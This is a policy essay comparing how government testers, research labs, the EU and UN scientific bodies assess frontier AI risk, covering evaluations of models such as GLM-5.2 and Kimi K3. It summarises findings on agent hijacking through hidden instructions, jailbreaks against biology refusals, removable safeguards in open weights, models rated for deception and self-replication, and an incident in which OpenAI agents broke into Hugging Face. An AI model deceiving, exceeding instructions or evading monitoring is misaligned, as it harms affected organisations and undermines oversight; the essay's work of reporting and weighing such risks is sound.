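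The models look almost equal in science and mathematics because those tests have become too easy to show a difference, but the gaps are large in programming and hacking. Z.AI had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. PortBench is better evidence than the public tests developers usually quote, because CAISI wrote it and keeps it private, so developers can't train a model on its tasks, even by accident.

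The report also covers agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that an AI agent will read. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, and none worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI also used software to invent new attacks, which GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than the other open models did, but not for as long as the American ones. This is the report's most favourable finding about GLM-5.2, and it is useful to a hospital that wants to run the model as an office assistant.

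CAISI asked each model a private set of sensitive biology questions. Another AI model judged whether each answer fully complied, and CAISI counted the expected keywords in each answer. GLM-5.2 complied more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese models. Publicly known tricks for bypassing refusals often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so an answer obtained this way was not necessarily more useful.

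Part of the gap with the American models comes from how CAISI ran the test. CAISI left on the filters that American companies place around their models, but ran GLM-5.2 with no filter, as someone who downloads it would. This is the right way to compare what a malicious user could get from each product, but it doesn't show that Z.AI trained its model to refuse less. CAISI also warns that GLM-5.2 might behave differently on Z.AI's own service.

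CAISI also left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, although anyone with the weights can remove them. The biology result is therefore a lower bound on what a determined user could get the model to answer. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so it is unknown how much they would help someone make a weapon.

### AISI and British law

Britain's testing body, AISI, is larger than its US counterpart but has no statutory basis. It is part of the government's science and technology department and relies on agreements with developers for access to closed models. In July 2024, the government promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill to impose them.

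A developer can therefore withhold a model or hand it over late. AISI has nevertheless tested most of the models that matter for hacking, including Mythos Preview before most of the world's banks could use it. Developers benefit too, because AISI's testers find faults that the companies can fix before release, and a good result reassures customers. This arrangement works until a developer has a reason to avoid a bad result. If AISI lacked access to Mythos 5.1, as an insider told Techzine, the arrangement also depends on the US government.

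AISI publishes more than any other government tester about how it reaches its results, including the number of attempts, the computing budget and the cost. It doesn't set a public threshold above which a model is too dangerous to release. Its finding that Kimi K3 can take over small, weakly defended networks gives a bank or a ministry a specific threat to prepare for, but the developer still decides whether to release the model.

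*AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that in October AISI also published technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models. The July case of OpenAI's unreleased research model had already shown why the training and evaluation period matters.

### The Shanghai laboratory's coloured zones

In China, the bodies that test for frontier risks are separate from the regulator that can stop a service. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Those checks mainly cover content, such as banned political material, discrimination and privacy violations. Research institutes do most of the published work on the risks of hacking, biological misuse and loss of control, but developers can ignore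 these institutes.

In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025), one of the first broad studies of this kind. The laboratory tested 18 models, eight Chinese, nine American and one French. Thirteen were open-weight. It also develops models but included none of its own.

The study applies a framework that the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI. For each risk, the framework considers where a model is in use, who might cause harm and what ability they would need. A red line marks an outcome that nobody should tolerate, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model could contribute to one. The two lines create three zones:

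- green, where a developer can release the model normally and keep monitoring it;
- yellow, where it should add protections and control who uses the model;
- red, where it should suspend development or release until the risk falls.

No model reached the red zone, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or for uncontrolled AI research, in which a model improves AI systems while secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion because they could shift people's opinions. A few models that reason at length before answering were in the yellow zone for deception or for copying themselves to other computers.

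The result for biology and chemistry was less definite. The laboratory tested whether models could find mistakes in laboratory procedures, whether they knew hazardous facts, and whether they refused to share them. Its summary table marks finding mistakes as green and hazardous knowledge as halfway between green and yellow. The laboratory said it could not rule out the yellow zone for most models, and that a firmer conclusion would need detailed study of how an attacker might use the answers.

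That is a careful way to report an uncertain result, but the framework's advice is unworkable for most of these models. Under the framework, a developer should control who uses a model that might be yellow. The developers of the 13 open-weight models could no longer do this when the study began, because the weights were already public. The coloured zones would be more useful if testers assigned them before the weights were released.

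The study was also soon out of date. Its green rating for hacking covered models available by 10 July 2025, and nine months later Mythos Preview was taking over simulated company networks. The laboratory updated the study in February 2026 with harder hacking scenarios and tests of protective measures. The update covered hacking, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, but it did not reassess biology, so the most uncertain result of 2025 stayed unresolved.

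### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI started a more regular assessment in November 2025. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform runs published tests on models from Chinese, American and European companies, covering hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. The platform scores each model's capability and safety separately, then combines the two scores into a risk index. A more capable model can therefore get a lower risk rating than a weaker one if it refuses harmful requests more reliably.

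Repeating the same tests on each new model shows a trend, which a single study can't, but it assesses each model in less depth. Public tests measure biological knowledge mostly through written questions, and developers may have trained their models on those questions. Combining ability and safety in one score also suits closed models better than open-weight ones, because someone who downloads a model can remove the refusals that raised its safety score. For an open-weight model, the ability score alone is a better guide to the risk of misuse.

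Concordia's independence also has limits. It wrote a framework for open-weight models with Z.AI, whose models are among those a platform like this has to evaluate. It has no power over Z.AI, and a low score could end the partnership. But its reliance on published tests does protect against this, because anyone with enough computing power can rerun them.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models it classes as posing systemic risk to test them, including with simulated attacks, to assess and reduce their risks to the Union, to report serious incidents and to protect the models against theft. These duties began in August 2025. A year later, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents and access, run its own evaluations, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,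 whichever is higher.

The minimum matters for small companies with powerful models. CAISI puts Z.AI's 2025 revenue at $105 million, and 3% of that is about $3 million. The €15 million limit is over five times that amount and well over a tenth of the company's revenue.

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. It names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. Signatories define levels of risk in advance, decide which levels they will accept and report the results to the AI Office. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The code sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for serious disruption of critical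 infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese companies.

European law treats open-weight models very differently from how the American review does. The AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork unless they are in the systemic-risk class, and posting weights on a public website counts as offering them in Europe. In principle, the AI Office could therefore demand Z.AI's or DeepSeek's test results. It would have trouble enforcing an order against a company with no European staff or assets, and an order to withdraw a model would not affect copies that people had already downloaded. The law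 is most useful before publication, when a developer that wants European customers still has a reason to comply.

The code lets developers set their own thresholds, so two companies can give equally capable models different ratings and both comply. Developers also only have to publish summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risk. Regulators in Brussels may eventually know more about frontier models than anyone else outside the companies, while people in Nairobi or Jakarta see very little of that information.

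### Why assessments of the same risk disagree

Results from these systems are hard to combine. In biology, for example, the Shanghai laboratory marked troubleshooting of experiments as green in July 2025. Five months later, AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the best models gave better troubleshooting advice than scientists with doctorates. CAISI then found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions than American models. These results may all be correct, because the assessments differ in at least four ways.

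The Shanghai study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were stronger models from the same companies and already available. Anthropic had put stricter protections on Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a weapon. AISI's results included models released after the Shanghai study. Some of the difference between the Shanghai study's "green" and AISI's "better than scientists" therefore comes from AISI testing stronger models.

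The Shanghai laboratory measured models' knowledge and refusals, while CAISI measured only refusals and how detailed the answers were. CAISI's test would therefore make a model that confidently gave wrong instructions look dangerous. It would also make a model that refused every question look safe, even if the model had the knowledge needed to make a pathogen and anyone could quickly remove the refusals.

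**Effort.** Testers find more ability when they give a model better instructions, more tools or more attempts. CAISI reports that the mathematics scores of GLM-5.2 were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.AI recommended. Attempts can matter even more. If a model has probability *p* of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

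A model that solves a task 20% of the time has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts and an 89% chance in ten. Two laboratories could therefore honestly report opposite results about whether the same model usually succeeds, because they allowed it different numbers of attempts.

The Shanghai study compared models with a threshold meant to represent danger, while CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with American models and set no threshold. GLM-5.2 would therefore look better in CAISI's charts if every American company weakened its safeguards, even though GLM-5.2 itself had not changed.

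Results on hacking agree more closely. AISI and CAISI both found that GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.6, although they mostly used different tasks. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint assessment of Kimi K3 two weeks later. The model and the 41 flaws were the same, so the difference must come from chance or from details of the set-up. It is too small to matter, but it shows roughly how precise these scores are.

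To separate these causes for biology, testers would have to run the same models through each other's tests with the same effort. They already share software, since AISI released its testing program, Inspect, for anyone to use, and both CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory ran tests with it. The questions are harder to share because a good test of dangerous biological knowledge is itself dangerous. Testers could still exchange models and settings, run their own secret questions, and compare how the models ranked. GLM-5.2 would be an easy model to start with because anyone can test it without permission.

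### The international network and its joint tests

Some friendly governments cooperate on AI assessment through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members came from Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Kenya is the only African member. In December 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with AISI as its coordinator. The new name is more accurate because the network develops methods and does not approve or reject models.

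Its first joint exercise was a 2024 trial in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. They found that minor differences in how each institute ran the tests could change the results. This helped motivate the later exercises, in which members agreed on methods in advance.

Singapore led the next exercise, in early 2025, which tested safeguards in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu, Farsi and Malay. Speakers of each language and an automatic grader both checked the answers. Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, and the grader sometimes disagreed with the speakers. An American or British institute working alone would have had trouble staffing this test, which addressed a local condition that a developer is likely to miss.

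The July 2025 exercise moved on to AI agents. One group tested whether agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud, and another tested hacking. The institutes learned that they had to read what an agent did at each step, because an agent could fail to cause harm by getting stuck, and someone who saw only the final score might mistake that for a refusal.

All three exercises used models that members could run themselves or access easily, and were meant to improve testing rather than to judge a new release. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 was closer to an assessment a government could act on, but only two countries took part.

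China is not a member, although it signed the declaration of the 2023 summit at which Britain and the United States announced their institutes. The exercise on languages included Mandarin and Cantonese, but no Chinese institute took part. In early 2025, Chinese organisations, including the Shanghai laboratory, formed an association to represent China in discussions of AI safety. Researchers on both sides still meet and write together. One example is the World Internet Conference report *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), which calls for coordinated evaluations with comparable results. It identifies cross-border exchange of risk information as one of the clearest gaps in the countries it reviewed.

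China's absence limits what the network can learn. Its members can download Chinese open-weight models only after release. A Chinese institute might be able to test them earlier and could explain what the developer had already tried.

### Are national bodies and alliances enough?

One argument for national assessment is that governments can test hacking ability better than an international body could. The best tests use unpatched flaws and methods that intelligence agencies want to keep secret. The NSA can build such tests because its staff have security clearances and long experience with this work. It would not share the tests with an organisation whose members include its rivals, so that organisation would have to use weaker ones.

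Governments can also act on what they find. The US government can stop an American company in an afternoon, as it did in June, and the European Union can threaten one with a fine. International organisations can usually only make requests. Allies can also work quickly when they want to. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot launched it, and few bodies with a hundred member states could work that fast.

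On this view, countries outside the alliance still benefit. A bank in Nairobi can read AISI's estimates of the lag for free. In an alliance, other members can also keep publishing if one stops. After CAISI stopped, Japan's institute reported on GLM-5.3 and AISI reported on Kimi K3.1 Pro, so outsiders still had some assessments to use.

Critics reply that national bodies choose what to test and put harm at home first. The bodies' published work supports the first complaint. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from late 2025, covered hacking, programming, science and mathematics. It also measured how closely the model followed Chinese Communist Party talking points (about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English) and how often people had downloaded it. It reported no results on biology or on safeguards against misuse. An American agency can reasonably study censorship and popularity, but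 a health ministry in Ghana deciding whether to use the model would have had other priorities.

The choice of models also has a national slant. CAISI has assessed the Chinese models DeepSeek, Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, using American models mainly for comparison. People abroad use both Chinese and American models, and the July accidents involved American ones. The slant is harder to correct because NIST tells CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so a finding that would help a foreign regulator restrict an American model conflicts with part of CAISI's job. The Shanghai study covers a more even mix of models, and the British reports use the same tests for American and Chinese models.

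The complaint about harm is harder to confirm, because these reports hardly measure harm at all. They measure what a model can do or whether it refuses requests, and those results apply equally in every country. AISI's estimate that open models trail by four to seven months, for example, doesn't favour Britain. Any home bias would enter later, when officials decide how much danger is acceptable and who will get early access. The executive order shows where this could happen in the United States, since it directs agencies to help American rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. Any government would do the same. But the American threshold is secret, so nobody abroad can tell whether it accounts for countries that install patches more slowly.

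National testing therefore provides much of the technical evidence that other countries need, and an international body would waste money by repeating it. But the evidence doesn't show those countries how many of their own hospitals are exposed, and the supply can stop at any time, as CAISI's did after July. Access to models is just as insecure. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, asks whether the unpublished American rules prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If they do, Britain could lose early access to American models even if neither AISI nor any developer wanted that.

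## The International AI Safety Report and the United Nations scientific panel

While national bodies test individual models, two international groups of scientists review the research on AI as a whole and explain it to governments. One writes the International AI Safety Report, a series that began at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The other is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

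### Who writes the reports

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews what general-purpose AI can do, which risks it creates and how well people can manage them. It is the second edition in a series commissioned by the countries at Bletchley. More than 100 experts contributed, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member of an advisory panel, but according to Bengio and colleagues, the experts had full discretion over the text. Thirty countries backed the first edition in January 2025, but the United States withheld its support from the second.

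The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. They come from all five of the UN's regional groups, with two each from the United States and China. Members promise not to take instructions from any government. The Assembly can't edit the panel's findings, which are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

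| | International AI Safety Report | United Nations panel |
|---|---|---|
| Task | review evidence on the abilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | review evidence on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military AI |
| Authors | over 100 experts under one chair | 40 experts, two of them co-chairs |
| Role of governments | nominate advisers | appoint members for three years |
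| Timetable | editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with short updates between them | preliminary report in July 2026, full report in 2027, briefs as needed |
| Policy recommendations | none | none |

The UN panel wrote its preliminary report in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. Each year it presents its findings to governments at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the next will be in New York in May 2027, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026).

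Both groups show disagreement mostly by giving a range of views or results. The first safety report gave possible rates of future progress from slow to extremely rapid. The United Nations panel, whose mandate includes recording scientific disagreements, reports conflicting results together. For example, employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others in the United States, while Danish data show almost no effect. The panel also lists questions that it can't yet answer. But its text represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point, so a reader can't tell which members objected to what, or whether half the panel or only one member believes the most alarming forecast.

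The two groups are also less independent of each other than they look. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. At least three other UN panel members (Bernhard Schölkopf, Teresa Ludermir and Balaraman Ravindran) also worked on the 2026 safety report, and the UN panel cites that report repeatedly. When the two groups agree, they are often relying on the same studies and some of the same people.

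### What they found about open models, safeguards and borders

The International AI Safety Report warns that nobody can recall an open-weight model's weights and that people with the technical skill can remove its safeguards, according to Intelligibberish's *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning* (2026). The UN panel rates developers' ability to limit misuse as "almost none" for open-weight models and "maximum but currently insufficient" for closed ones. It wants the safety gap between the two kinds of model closed as open ones become able to threaten national infrastructure.

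The UN panel nevertheless regards open models as valuable. Its November brief described adapting them to local needs as one way for a country to gain its own AI capacity, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The two positions are compatible, because a small open model that a farming ministry adapts to identify crop diseases poses little danger to hospitals. The difficult cases are models that are both useful to the ministry and good at hacking. The preliminary report gives no level of ability at which the danger would outweigh the benefits.

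Safeguards are improving, but the safety report found that people can still get around them and that companies' economic incentives discourage openness (heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*). The number of companies with a framework for managing risk more than doubled in 2025, but nobody knows how well these frameworks work in practice (AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*). The UN panel adds that developers set their own thresholds for restricting a model, and that no outsider verifies them. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, and found that their effects are rarely measured.

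The safety report's first edition indirectly addressed the danger of harm spreading between countries when it warned about dependence on a few model providers and failures that cascade through connected infrastructure. The UN panel addressed the danger directly in September 2026, in a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The panel concluded that a local failure could spread across national boundaries and that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. This warning is based largely on one well-documented accident, and neither group has estimated how often such failures cross borders.

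### The capacity gap between states

The UN panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. It blames the concentration of computing power, evaluation skills and data in the places that build AI. Most governments therefore depend on systems they can't build, inspect, audit or fully adapt. The panel's finding about expertise is a judgement rather than a count, but it is consistent with the World Internet Conference's finding that evaluation was a weak point in most of the 24 countries it reviewed.

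Many countries also have little influence over the rules. The UN panel cites a 2025 finding by the UN's trade and development agency that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Participation has since improved. The July dialogue in Geneva included 111 countries that had never joined any discussion of AI before, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). But attending a dialogue doesn't give a country the means to test AI models.

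The gap is also wide in emergency response. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, said in November that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six (Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026)). The smaller number of low-income countries can't explain a gap of this size. If a low-income country learned that a new model could break into its hospitals' computers, it might have no team to find the vulnerable ones, so even a seven-month lag would give it little useful time to prepare.

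Countries without a frontier laboratory can do some testing themselves. The UN panel's November brief recommends sets of test questions written with native speakers, because people can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little data (UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*). A health ministry could use such a set to check whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice in Haitian Creole. Testing whether the same model can take over a company network requires much rarer skills and far more computing, so small countries will probably keep relying on others for that.

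### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers need evidence before they make costly decisions about AI, but it may arrive too late for them to act on it. The International AI Safety Report calls this the "evidence dilemma", and the UN panel has adopted the term. A government that acts early may pay for measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but one that waits for proof may get it only after a dangerous model's weights are public.

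A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a protective measure costs *c* and would fully prevent a harm of size *H*. The danger is real with probability *p*. If it is real, proof arrives in time to act with probability *q*. Acting now costs *c*. A government that waits pays for the measure only if the proof arrives in time, and otherwise suffers the harm:

expected cost of waiting = p × [q × c + (1 − q) × H].

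Suppose the measure costs 2, the harm would cost 20, and the danger has a 20% chance of being real. If proof would arrive in time 90% of the time, waiting costs 0.76 on average, and the government should wait. If it would arrive in time only 20% of the time, waiting costs 3.28 on average, and acting now is cheaper. The two choices cost the same when *q*, the chance that proof would arrive in time, is about 56%.

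With a closed model, *q* is fairly high for many dangers, because the developer can add a filter after someone finds the problem. It is lower for open weights, because if someone finds a danger a month after release, the developer can no longer withhold them. Some measures are worthwhile even if the warnings about AI prove wrong. Faster software updates, for example, also protect hospitals from human hackers. The dilemma is hardest for measures that have large drawbacks and help only if the danger is real, such as delaying a useful model for a year.

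UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "Do not wait" when he introduced the preliminary report (United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026)). That was his own conclusion; the panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. The right time to act differs from one measure to another.

### Publication dates and model releases

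How long policymakers wait for evidence depends partly on when the two groups publish. The table compares their publications with model releases from about the same time.

| Publication | Date | Models at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| Safety report, first edition | 29 January 2025 | DeepSeek's R1, the same month |
| Safety report, two short updates | October and November 2025 | Opus 4.5, in November |
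| Safety report, second edition | 3 February 2026 | Opus 4.6, in February; Mythos Preview, in April |
| UN panel, preliminary report | 1 July 2026 | Fable 5, restored the same day; Kimi K3, 15 days later |
| UN panel, brief on AI agents | 21 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September |
| UN panel, brief on capacity | 22 November 2026 | weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November |

A frontier model can be announced and then matched by an open-weight model between two editions of an annual report. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months after the second safety report, and less than five months later Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, which had comparable abilities. A government that relied on the safety report's annual editions would have read about neither model before the weights were public. The UN panel's preliminary report came out between the two releases. It described in detail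 the flaws that Mythos Preview had found, but it didn't estimate when an open-weight model would catch up. A hospital would have needed that estimate to plan its repairs.

The UN panel's own figures show how quickly such reports age. It cites a study in which the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete doubled every four to seven months. With a doubling time of *d* months, the growth between two annual reports is

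growth = 2^(12/d).

That is a factor of 3.3 if *d* is seven months and 8 if it is four months. An annual report could therefore describe agents that handle two-hour tasks while the newest agents handle tasks of 7 to 16 hours.

In Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the safety report's leaders said they were publishing short updates because one report a year is not enough. When the first edition came out, models that reason at length before answering were new and their implications uncertain. The October 2025 update covered the abilities these models had gained since then.

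### Limits of mandate and limits of evidence

Neither group tests models or estimates the risk to individual countries. They also can't make companies disclose anything and have no right to see confidential test results. Some of these limits come from the groups' mandates, and others from a lack of evidence.

| What is missing | Main cause |
|---|---|
| the group's own tests of models | mandate: both groups review existing research |
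| power to compel disclosure | mandate: governments gave neither group any such power |
| a right to see confidential results | mandate: companies and governments choose what to share |
| risk estimates by country | evidence: most studies cover rich, English-speaking places |
| military uses of AI | mandate: the General Assembly excluded them from the UN panel's work |
| the risk that terrorists will use AI to cause a pandemic | evidence: the UN panel calls it poorly understood |

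Governments could vote to widen a mandate, but to fill a gap in the evidence they would have to pay for research that could take years. If the General Assembly gave its panel the right to read AISI's confidential results, the panel would learn more about what models can do, but it still wouldn't know how many hospitals in Ghana run vulnerable software. If Ghana surveyed its hospitals, the panel could use the results under its present mandate.

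The UN panel's mandate and a lack of evidence can both limit what it says about the same subject. In biology, the panel can't examine military programmes because its mandate excludes them. It is allowed to study misuse by terrorists, but it found too little evidence to say how large that risk is. A reader who sees only a short passage on biological weapons could wrongly conclude that the panel considers the danger small.

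A right to confidential information would also worsen a conflict of interest on the UN panel. Four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies and could learn about competitors' unreleased models, so the panel would need strict rules on who may see what. The conflict is less serious at present because members mostly read published research.

### The comparison with the climate panel

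The usual model for such bodies is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for the world's governments. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, compares the IPCC with the UN's AI panel. At the IPCC, governments help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports. Each cycle takes six to seven years, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more political.

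A cycle that long would be too slow for AI. Even if the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubled only every seven months, it would double 12 times in seven years, growing about 4,000-fold. Progress might slow long before then, but a report written at the start of the cycle would still be too outdated to be useful by the end. To keep up, the UN panel publishes a report every year and issues briefs between reports.

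The UN panel released its September brief less than four weeks after OpenAI's full account of the Hugging Face break-in, whereas an IPCC-style review would have taken years. The brief came out two days before the Security Council met to discuss the risks of frontier AI.

Briefs are quicker to produce than annual reports but, as Oweke notes, receive less scientific scrutiny, and the panel released this one as an "advance unedited version". The announcement made the sweeping claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Outside reviewers might well have asked for a milder sentence, even though the panel drew on wider research as well as the accident and was careful not to predict a severe loss of control.

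Critics also object that such bodies are political. The UN panel's main defence is its independence, since no government can strike out a sentence it dislikes. Developing countries had wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts, but richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Independence also leaves governments less committed to the panel's findings, because none of them has approved anything it wrote. A government that has approved an IPCC summary, by contrast, can't easily dismiss it soon afterwards.

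The panel can be independent of governments and still be subject to other influences. Four of its members come from technology companies, and it depends on money and other help from Germany, Japan, Spain and a foundation, the Omidyar Network Fund. The resolution that created the panel didn't settle who would write its working rules. At the IPCC, a body of all member states sets such rules, including the policy on conflicts of interest.

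Salvaggio (2026) makes a different criticism in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, arguing that the panel's attempt to be neutral is itself political because its definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and policies based on it may do the same. The definition describes AI as machines that "perceive, learn and act". But Salvaggio acknowledges that a passage in the report blames harm mainly on decisions about design and deployment, and the panel also notes that private firms make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. The criticism therefore applies more to the definition than to the rest of the report, although lawmakers are especially likely to copy a definition.

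### What governments want from the United Nations

In September 2026, 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The speakers agreed that the subject was important, but not that the UN should take charge of it.

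The United States is the most prominent opponent. At the Security Council on 23 September, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, objected to letting talks between countries "drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen in November, Trump also opposed global rules. But the administration accepts some cooperation. It agreed to a channel with China for reporting incidents, and the UN expected a senior American diplomat at its AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. The administration seems to object more to rules made by a large international body than to exchanging information.

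China took the opposite position at the Security Council, and in November Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks. Fudan University's article on the preliminary report, a Chinese academic view rather than an official one, praises it for putting the global South at the centre of governance. The article also notes that the panel recognised Chinese developers' contribution to open-weight AI. Beijing gives up little by supporting the panel, because the panel can't make DeepSeek or Moonshot disclose anything. A better test of China's position would be whether it allowed an international body to examine a Chinese model before release.

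Developing countries want more influence over the rules and a larger share of the benefits. In Bridgetown, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. She agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to cut off a company's models in an emergency. She called this "a condition of the sale". This power would work for a closed model that Barbados buys, but not against an attacker abroad or a model that people have already downloaded.

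Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, and the summit's call to action asked for more investment in AI capacity in the global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres gave member states a year to develop the common framework for managing AI risk that he asked for. He wants it to include shared approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. Gill had said that countries could use the framework to build their own safety institutions, and that it would not be a treaty or regulation.

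That description answers part of the American objection, but voluntary principles can become binding in practice. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, told the summit that companies should have to accept the principles of a separate French-led call on AI security before they could sell in a market. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed that call. If large markets treated the UN framework the same way, American developers would have to follow rules that the US government had never accepted. Countries such as Barbados might welcome this, because a company can easily ignore conditions set by one small country, but not the same conditions set by dozens.

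Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to win support for the framework. Meanwhile, some countries are working in smaller groups. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed Norway and Finland's call for control of frontier models. Such a group can act without the consent of the United States or China, but it can't by itself obtain test results from companies in either country.

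## What a comprehensive international assessment would have to cover

Governments can't write the common framework that Guterres asked for until they agree on what an assessment of a frontier model should contain. National testers mostly measure what a model can do. In the cases of 2025 and 2026, the danger to a country also depended on who got the model and when, and on how well that country could defend itself. A comprehensive assessment would therefore need seven parts.

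| Part | What to measure | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | success in hacking, useful help with dangerous biology and chemistry, actions outside instructions | developers and national testers |
| Unreleased models | what a company runs internally, and how closely staff watch it | developers |
| Spread | time until others have the capability, by each route | testers for open weights, developers for distillation and theft |
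| Safeguards | share of harmful requests that safeguards still block after each kind of spread | developers, and anyone who downloads the weights |
| Exposure and defences | systems with unrepaired flaws, time to stop an intruder and recover | hospitals, banks, software suppliers, response teams |
| Benefits | flaws repaired and services improved, including in local languages | users and ministries |
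| Effects of restriction | attacks avoided, repairs and other uses lost, substitutes adopted | developers, and the people they turn away |

Hacking is the easiest capability to measure because a computer can check whether an attack on a test network worked. The most useful results are the success rate over many attempts and the cost of each success. Biology and chemistry are harder because a written test shows what a model knows, but not whether a beginner could use its answers. To find out, researchers can give one group of beginners the model and another only the internet, then compare how many in each group complete a harmless procedure that needs the same skills as a dangerous one. These controlled trials are slow and expensive, so an assessor would save them for models whose written test results don't rule out danger. For loss of control, testers would count how often a model exceeds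 its instructions, hides its actions or evades monitoring.

Outsiders know least about unreleased models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish three figures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what outside evaluators can learn. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so other governments have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

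An assessment should give a range of dates for spread by each route and revise it after every major release. OpenAI expects that models from around the world, including open ones, will increasingly approach today's frontier. The assessment should also test safeguards separately for each way of getting the model. A tester could send the same harmful requests to the developer's own service, a reseller, the downloaded weights and a retrained copy. A government would learn more from the four resulting percentages than from a general statement that the model is safe.

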